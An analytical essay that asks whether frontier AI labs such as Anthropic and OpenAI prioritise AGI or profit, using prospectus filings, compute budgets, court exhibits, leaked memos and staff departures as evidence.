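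The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the same purpose as the company's founding documents, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Anthropic must balance this purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The cover doesn't rank the three. If Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan is right, the company rarely has to rank them when it decides what to research, because an investor who cared only about money would want Anthropic to automate AI research as much as someone who cared only about AGI would.

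### AGI as a way to raise money

Sceptics say the two aims look so similar simply because AGI is part of the sales pitch. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that the idea of AGI attracts investment and recruits and helps sell software to businesses. He begins with a 2019 interview in which Altman said OpenAI had "no idea" how it might one day make money. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he really believed it.

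Merchant thinks Altman was being honest, but also that the promise suited a decade of very low interest rates, when investors would pay for scale and grandeur without a business plan. When rates rose and OpenAI needed a great deal of computing, the story of AGI helped it raise money while it worked out what to sell. The story could do this whether or not Altman believed it, so Merchant's account is compatible with a sincere founder. Merchant also suggests that OpenAI was probably never as altruistic as it claimed, and that Altman and co-founder Elon Musk used it partly to hold back Google. The evidence for that is thinner. Altman did write to Musk in 2015 that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build such AI first, but a person who feared badly managed AI might have written the same thing.

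Anthropic has faced similar accusations. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reported that the magazine called the company's public messaging a master class in "narrative capture". One of the magazine's examples was a speech in which co-founder Jack Clark told bankers and lawmakers that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", advertising its products by saying how dangerous they were. Days after filing confidentially to go public, the company had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

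How much the story is worth to investors depends on how they value the rest of the business. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, wrote that the share sale made sense only to someone who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to superintelligence. *Frontier AI Labs* had offered a less dramatic case for investing in such companies. It assumed that AI would affect work worth $8 trillion a year in wages in Western countries and eliminate 20% of the jobs, and that AI companies would collect about 20% of the savings, or about $320 billion a year. It treated AGI as a "call option", a chance of a much larger gain on top of an ordinary business.

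Even a small chance of building AGI can add a lot to a lab's value. If investors saw a 5% chance that a lab would create $10 trillion of value by building AGI, they might pay $500 billion more for the lab. A profit-first lab therefore has a strong reason to talk about AGI, so such talk does little to distinguish it from an AGI-first lab. To tell them apart, an observer needs cases in which acting on its claims about AGI cost the lab money.

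### What labs have given up

Anthropic kept its first chatbot off the market in 2022 and restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, but both decisions may also have helped it commercially. Its dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by profit. In February 2026, the company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

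The dispute has been expensive and continues. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The prospectus warns that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic may not have expected the government to react so strongly, and it may have feared that staff would leave if it gave in. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the terms. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose business rather than allow some uses of AI, but it isn't evidence about how much they want AGI.

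Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping the pledge would be a very costly signal, but so far it is mostly a promise, and it would still leave each of them extremely rich.

#### The pledge to pause

In the month of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if safety measures fell behind. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was advocating a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the prospectus, where Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals did but wanted the other measures for slowing AI to apply to the whole industry.

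A lab that cared mainly about safety could have reached this position honestly. If one of three evenly matched labs pauses for six months, the other two carry on, so AI advances almost as fast and the most cautious lab loses influence. A lab that cared mainly about profit would also have wanted to drop the commitment. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a safety-first lab in Anthropic's place would have dropped it 50% of the time and a profit-first lab 90% of the time. Dropping it would then lower an observer's confidence that Anthropic put safety first from 50% to 36%, which is a real change but far from proof.

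The refusal and the dropped pledge look contradictory only if Anthropic was choosing between money and principle. Anthropic lost customers by refusing the Pentagon but could still train better models, while a pause would have meant losing its place among the leading labs. Both decisions fit a company that will give up some revenue for its principles but won't fall behind. They would also fit a company whose leaders thought staying at the frontier was the best way to make AI safe.

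That is roughly what Anthropic's leaders say. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected to draft legislation that Anthropic had privately circulated to lawmakers. He asked why anyone should trust the company. Amodei answered that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a lab at the frontier raises standards for everyone by building AI responsibly.

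The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, organised a much larger protest the following month. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

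Amodei's reply to Calvin is also Anthropic's general answer to this charge, and there is some evidence for it. After Anthropic published its first policy on when to pause, in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies within about eight months. But a lab's example can also lower standards, and Anthropic has not explained why its retreat in February should have had less influence than its original promise. The argument also justifies almost anything a profit-first lab would do. Better models, more customers and a successful share sale would all help Anthropic stay at the frontier, so none of them could show that it had abandoned the mission.

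### Whom the legal structures bind

Companies can try to make such promises enforceable through contracts and corporate law. OpenAI has tried this in several ways since its founding as a nonprofit in 2015. Its charter contains the promise to help a safer rival that is close to AGI, but the charter is a statement of principles that customers and competitors have no obvious way to enforce.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit's control. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Below the cap, these investors wanted profit as much as any others. The cap would have changed their incentives only if OpenAI had become enormously profitable, which its leaders expected AGI to make possible.

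The cap on investors' returns helps explain the $100 billion definition of AGI in the Microsoft contract. Microsoft's rights to new technology would lapse once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay its earliest investors, including Microsoft, everything it had promised them. Without such a test, OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Since the revisions of 2025 and 2026, both companies have had less money at stake in whether AGI is declared.

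OpenAI also removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Altman had said in May that a cap made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not when there are many. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits, also obtained a condition that the directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. On paper this condition is stronger than an ordinary duty to balance interests, and public officials can try to enforce it.

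Axios called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". The comparison is a little misleading, since OpenAI's business now has the same status. The status by itself allows a company to sacrifice profit for its mission more than it requires it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, so people whom an AI system might harm can't sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need shares worth at least $2 million, or 2% of the total if that is less. Courts will also generally accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have made it. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

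Anthropic's voting rules matter more. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so an investor who bought every ordinary share on the market would still hold a minority of those votes. The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), concluded that Wall Street would pay for Anthropic's ambitions but not necessarily "call the shots".

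These rules keep outside shareholders from forcing the company to put profit first, but they can't make the founders prioritize the mission. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and considers it well suited to good governance but not to AI safety in particular. Because the founders have so much control, Anthropic's choices should reflect their aims more than an ordinary listed company's choices reflect its founders' aims. But Anthropic's founders still have to pay for chips and keep employees who could leave for a competitor.

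Employees can also defeat a formal power, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back.

### Labs under less pressure to sell

Some labs can pursue AGI without first finding customers, which makes them a useful comparison. In January 2026, TechCrunch's *A new test for AI labs* proposed a five-level scale for how hard companies that build their own models are trying to make money, whether or not they succeed. Companies at level five already earn millions of dollars a day, those at level four have a detailed plan to become very rich, and those at level three have product ideas that they will reveal later. Companies at level two have the outline of a plan, and those at level one seem content not to have a plan.

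OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business share the top level, and Safe Superintelligence is at the bottom. The scale describes commercial ambition well, but a lower score doesn't mean more devotion to AGI. Safe Superintelligence has said since its founding in 2024 that superintelligence will be its only product, and OpenAI has a very similar goal despite its almost opposite score.

Safe Superintelligence is also a test of the idea that revenue leads to progress. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Dwarkesh in November 2025 that the company had raised $3 billion and that its research budget was closer to those of larger labs than their total funding suggests, because they spend much of their money on serving customers, product engineers and sales staff. Anthropic's accounts give this some support. In the first half of 2026, it spent over $3 billion on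 marketing and about $9.7 billion on computing for model research. But that research computing spending was still more than three times Safe Superintelligence's entire funding. Outsiders can't compare the results, because Safe Superintelligence has released no model.

Sutskever also said he might change the plan if AGI turned out to be a long way off, or if he decided that people needed to see powerful AI in use. The first reason fits the example of the delayed data center. The longer a lab expects to wait for AGI, the more sense it makes to find customers, even if it cares only about AGI.

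Google and Meta can pay for AI with money from advertising. *Frontier AI Labs* points out that their existing businesses can absorb the billions it costs to serve people who use AI for free, and that Google saves money by designing its own chips. In 2025 Meta spent $14 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to run its superintelligence lab. The need to fund research is therefore a weaker explanation for a Google or Meta product than for one from OpenAI. A free Gemini feature may simply protect Google's search business, which would be worth doing even if AGI were impossible.

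Even so, the largest companies can't ignore investors. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, despite owning one of the most profitable businesses in the world.

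## What do budgets and internal records show that products do not?

Computing is the biggest expense at most frontier labs, so how a lab divides it should show the lab's priorities better than its products do. Journalists have obtained some labs' accounts, and companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose theirs.

### How much computing goes into research

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, using figures that OpenAI showed investors that September and reporters later saw. The figures listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. The research cost was amortized over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which would put OpenAI's actual research spending at $2 billion. It didn't know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so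 it added the $3 billion and the $2 billion to get $5 billion of research compute, meaning all the computing used to develop models.

By this estimate, 74% of OpenAI's computing budget went to developing models and 26% to running them for customers. The two-year assumption makes fairly little difference, since a four-year spread would have put research compute at $7 billion and its share at 80%. The figures have other weaknesses, because they included forecasts for the last three months of 2024 and probably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

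Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. That was about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Final training runs also took a minority of research compute at two other developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that is catching up can skip some experiments by copying what worked elsewhere, which might explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's.

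The two companies' filings also allow a comparison with Anthropic. Epoch AI took its Anthropic figures from reports in The Information and calls them somewhat speculative. The percentages in brackets are shares of total spending.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
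| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
| Research as a share of computing | 60% | 79% | 95% |

One of the two MiniMax figures must be wrong. The table lists $142 million in research compute spending over nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months ending on the same date.

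Z.ai's research share was far higher than Anthropic's, but this may be because Z.ai had few customers to serve. If its research spending had stayed at $183 million while its inference bill grew to $122 million, its research share would have fallen to Anthropic's 60% with no change in its commitment to AGI.

### OpenAI's accounts and forecasts

In June 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. The table uses figures from Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and adds growth rates and shares calculated from them.

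| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7 times |
| Research as a share of all costs | 63% | 56% | |

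The 2024 column fits Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well, since $5 billion of research compute would leave $2.8 billion for researchers' pay and other costs.

In 2025, OpenAI added $11.4 billion to its research spending and only $4.6 billion to marketing. Research still fell as a share of costs, and marketing spending grew twice as fast as research spending, which could suggest that the lab is becoming an ordinary company. I'd give more weight to the dollar amounts, because research's share can fall merely because the company has found customers.

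Other figures for the same year don't quite match. The accounts imply a gross margin of 43%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an adjusted margin of 33%. Sacra, which collects data on private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion, more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in the accounts. OpenAI may count the cost of serving some free users as marketing. Microsoft charged OpenAI $527 million for marketing, but nobody has said what the charge covered.

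OpenAI has forecast that most of its computing spending will go to development. In early 2026, the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's summary of documents obtained by The Information. Training would account for nearly $440 billion, or about two-thirds. In 2026, training would cost $32 billion, slightly more than the $30 billion of revenue that OpenAI then expected for the year. The Wall Street Journal reported a forecast of $121 billion for research computing in 2028.

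These forecasts change quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI publicly told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July company presentation put the figure at $856 billion, but cautions that the later number may include more kinds of infrastructure. Early in the year OpenAI expected to use $25 billion of cash in 2026, but by December it expected to use $45 billion.

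### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus replaced several leaked figures with official ones. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $8.9 billion covers both training models and serving customers, so the figure of about $9.7 billion for research computing alone over the same six months can't be right under the filing's definition. It may include researchers' pay.

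Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was an accounting loss, not money spent on research. Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors could convert into shares, and a rise in the value of such notes is recorded as a loss. For example, if an investor lends a company $1 billion for a note that converts into 1% of its shares, and the company's value then rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the note becomes worth $9 billion. The company records an $8 billion loss, although it has paid out nothing. Revaluations like this produced $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, and Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to a similar adjustment.

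The operating loss, which leaves out such revaluations, was $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used over the half-year. OpenAI's net loss for 2025, the year it restructured, was $38.5 billion, while its operating loss was $20.9 billion. The difference was partly due to a $41.6 billion revaluation.

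Anthropic was losing money again by the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI's was about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Mowshowitz gives Anthropic an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the same quarter. Both can be true, since adjusted figures usually leave out costs such as stock-based pay.

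OpenAI's much larger loss doesn't show that it cares more about AGI. A loss can come from an investment, a deliberate sacrifice or a shortage of customers, and all three appear the same way in the accounts.

#### The leaked draft and the filing

Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September, four weeks before the company filed it publicly. Gruber quotes the Reuters report that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. This implies costs of over $12.6 billion, at least $2.9 billion more than Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI used a measure of loss that leaves out some expenses, such as the falling value of equipment. If Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute, that was about a third of its costs, rather than the 42% implied by Epoch AI's total.

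The figures for Anthropic's future computing differ even more. The draft gave $518 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found $542 billion to $567 billion in the filing, under contracts lasting one to twenty years. Parekh and Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion. Forlini separately mentions up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic. If the categories don't overlap, adding these to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which may explain the higher total.

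Whichever total is right, Anthropic has bet heavily that it will need the chips. But a company could sign the same contracts whether it expected AGI in 2029 or only a great many paying programmers.

Accounting rules also make the two companies hard to compare. Anthropic counts everything a customer pays through a cloud company such as Amazon as revenue, and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Suppose a customer pays $100, of which Amazon keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $40 on research and $30 on serving. Research is then 44% of Anthropic's costs. If Anthropic recorded only the $80 it received, the same $40 would be 57% of its costs.

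### Why a research budget doesn't reveal a goal

A company that resells other people's models needs no research compute, so a large research budget shows that a company builds its own. It is much weaker evidence of why the company builds them. Models go out of date within months, so even a company interested only in sales would need research this year to have a competitive product next year.

OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was 147% of that year's revenue, but this doesn't show that the lab puts science far above business, because much of the research was for models that it would sell later. The same spending is 55% of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI expects to take in during 2026. Anthropic's research compute in 2025 cost nearly as much as the year's revenue, and the company then took in four times that amount in the first six months of 2026. A profit-first lab that foresaw such growth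 would have spent at least as much.

Research spending can also follow sales. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute in 2025. They find this plausible partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

A breakdown of research spending by project would be more useful than a total. Imagine two labs that each spend $10 billion on research compute. One puts nearly all of it into a better coding model for next spring. The other puts $3 billion into getting models to learn from experience, with no product planned. The second lab is more likely to be AGI-first, although its leaders might just think such a model would sell extraordinarily well. The forecasts executives saw when they approved the project would help settle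 this, because a lab that went ahead expecting to lose money would show a real preference for the research. Knowing which projects lost their chips first in a shortage would help almost as much.

Outsiders have seen one allocation at this level of detail. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to use over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI's total research budget was growing fast throughout, so outsiders could not have detected the shortfall from the total alone.

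### Why a filing is better evidence than a blog post

A company faces much more legal risk for an error in a prospectus than for one on its blog. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas an investor who sues over a blog post usually has to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Anyone who lies in the registration statement can go to prison, and the company's directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay for errors in it unless they can show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

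A prospectus is a credible signal because its issuer is legally liable for false statements in it. A confidential draft doesn't carry this liability, which is a reason to prefer the filing to the September leak. However, the government doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has judged its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

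The threat of a lawsuit deters false statements best when a court can check them. Shareholders would have had an excellent case if Anthropic had overstated its revenue by $2 billion, but they could not easily prove that its leaders cared less about humanity than the prospectus implies. Judges also tend to dismiss vague statements of good intentions as salesmanship, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The law therefore protects readers less from false claims about motives than from false claims about money, although motives are what people most want to learn about from the filing.

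A company also writes its prospectus for people who may buy the shares. Warnings help protect the company, because an investor who was told about a danger can't easily sue over it later. Parekh counts 94 pages of risk factors in a 335-page prospectus. But too much alarm would put buyers off. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company.

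That would fit his complaint that the company plays down the sacrifices it would make for safety. A blog post for recruits and policymakers might exaggerate them.

### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Court cases have made public documents that were never meant for investors. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run the company as a nonprofit for the public good.

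One of the exhibits shows that even a lab's insiders can be unsure what its leaders want. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company, Sutskever, then the research director, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He worried that Musk might end up with absolute control over AGI. He also told Altman, "we don't understand your cost function", using the machine-learning term for what a system is trying to minimise, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

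Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Altman for nearly two years and had heard his reasons in private, but they still weren't sure of his motives. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about inferring those motives from the price of a model. The email doesn't show that Altman was insincere. Sutskever and Brockman wrote it during a negotiation, and they went on working with him for years.

Brockman's private notes from the same period became public in January 2026. In one he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In others he worried that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk, and that a promise to stay a nonprofit would be a lie if OpenAI changed its structure a few months later. The judge cited the notes when she allowed the case to go to trial. Brockman testified that spring that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion.

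People have little reason to lie in their diaries, so the notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich in 2017, but they don't show that he wanted wealth more than AGI. He could have wanted both, and since OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, he didn't obviously have to choose. The notes are also weak evidence of what OpenAI as a whole wanted nine years later.

Musk's lawyers chose these passages from many pages because they needed to prove a betrayal. OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, which it said changed the passages' meaning, and emails in which Musk supported a for-profit company and sought control of it. Neither side needed the routine messages in which people at OpenAI discussed experiments or ordered chips, though those might reveal more about the company's usual priorities.

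Testimony has an advantage over emails because the other side can question the witness, who risks prosecution for lying. But witnesses forget, and most of the important ones here had a fortune or a reputation at stake. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever discussed the 52-page memo he wrote for the board before it dismissed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and Sutskever acknowledged that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The memo is a reason to be cautious about Altman's public statements, but even if the accusation is true, he could still want AGI above everything else.

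The trial didn't settle the question of motive. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### Leaked memos

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal. To free people for this, OpenAI would delay work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

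The memo is good evidence of how OpenAI meant to divide its employees' time for a couple of months, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the company's motive was commercial. Altman put a consumer product first when a competitor threatened it, which could suggest a commercial motive, but he also delayed advertising, which could suggest the opposite. The delay was short, since OpenAI began testing ads in February, and the company could sell more advertising later if it kept its audience.

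In another memo, leaked less than two weeks earlier, Altman warned of a difficult period because of Google's progress and said that most of the research team had to stay focused on superintelligence even if OpenAI fell behind for a while. The two memos can be consistent, since this one was mainly about researchers and the other mainly about ChatGPT, but a reader who saw only one would get a rather different idea of the company.

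A leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, published by WIRED, gives a better view of how the company's leaders justify a compromise. In July 2025 Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states even though he expected some of the money to enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that it would be harder to stay at the frontier without this capital.

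In his memo to employees, Amodei gave much the same reason that he gives the public for other compromises, which is some evidence that he believes it. But the memo was only partly private, because it went to hundreds of people, many of whom had joined because of the mission. He also expected critics to call the decision hypocritical.

Leakers and reporters also choose which internal records outsiders see. An employee who is angry about a decision is more likely to leak the memo than one who found it sensible, and a reporter is more likely to publish a memo declaring a "code red" than one saying that plans haven't changed.

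### People who left

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, which agrees with Fortune's report about the unkept promise. Leike was a well-placed witness on that point because he knew what his team had requested and received. He knew less about whether the chips went to products or to other research, and he soon took a job at Anthropic, a competitor.

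Daniel Kokotajlo's departure a month earlier comes closer to a costly signal. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing he would lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported on it, and he kept the shares. His willingness to lose them is strong evidence that he sincerely doubted that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, though he could still have been wrong. The agreement also biased the evidence, because outsiders heard little from former employees who had signed it.

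Later departures had more to do with products. Jerry Tworek, who had helped lead the work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. Zoë Hitzig resigned the next month as OpenAI began testing ads. She accepted that the company needed the money, and wrote in The New York Times that she didn't consider advertising immoral, but she feared that it would gradually give OpenAI reasons to exploit what people had confided to ChatGPT.

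Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, also left in the same month and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave few details, so his letter is hard to use as evidence of anything specific.

People who are content with a lab's priorities mostly stay and say nothing, and those who leave for more money seldom explain why in public. A handful of resignation letters therefore can't show what most researchers think. The letters are more useful when they contain a claim that someone can check against the budget.

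In February 2026, current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research, and that researchers working on other things struggled to get computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. His reply is compatible with the company's accounts, in which research is more than half of all spending. But the accounts don't separate foundational research from work on the next version of ChatGPT, and the employees' complaint was about the balance between the two.
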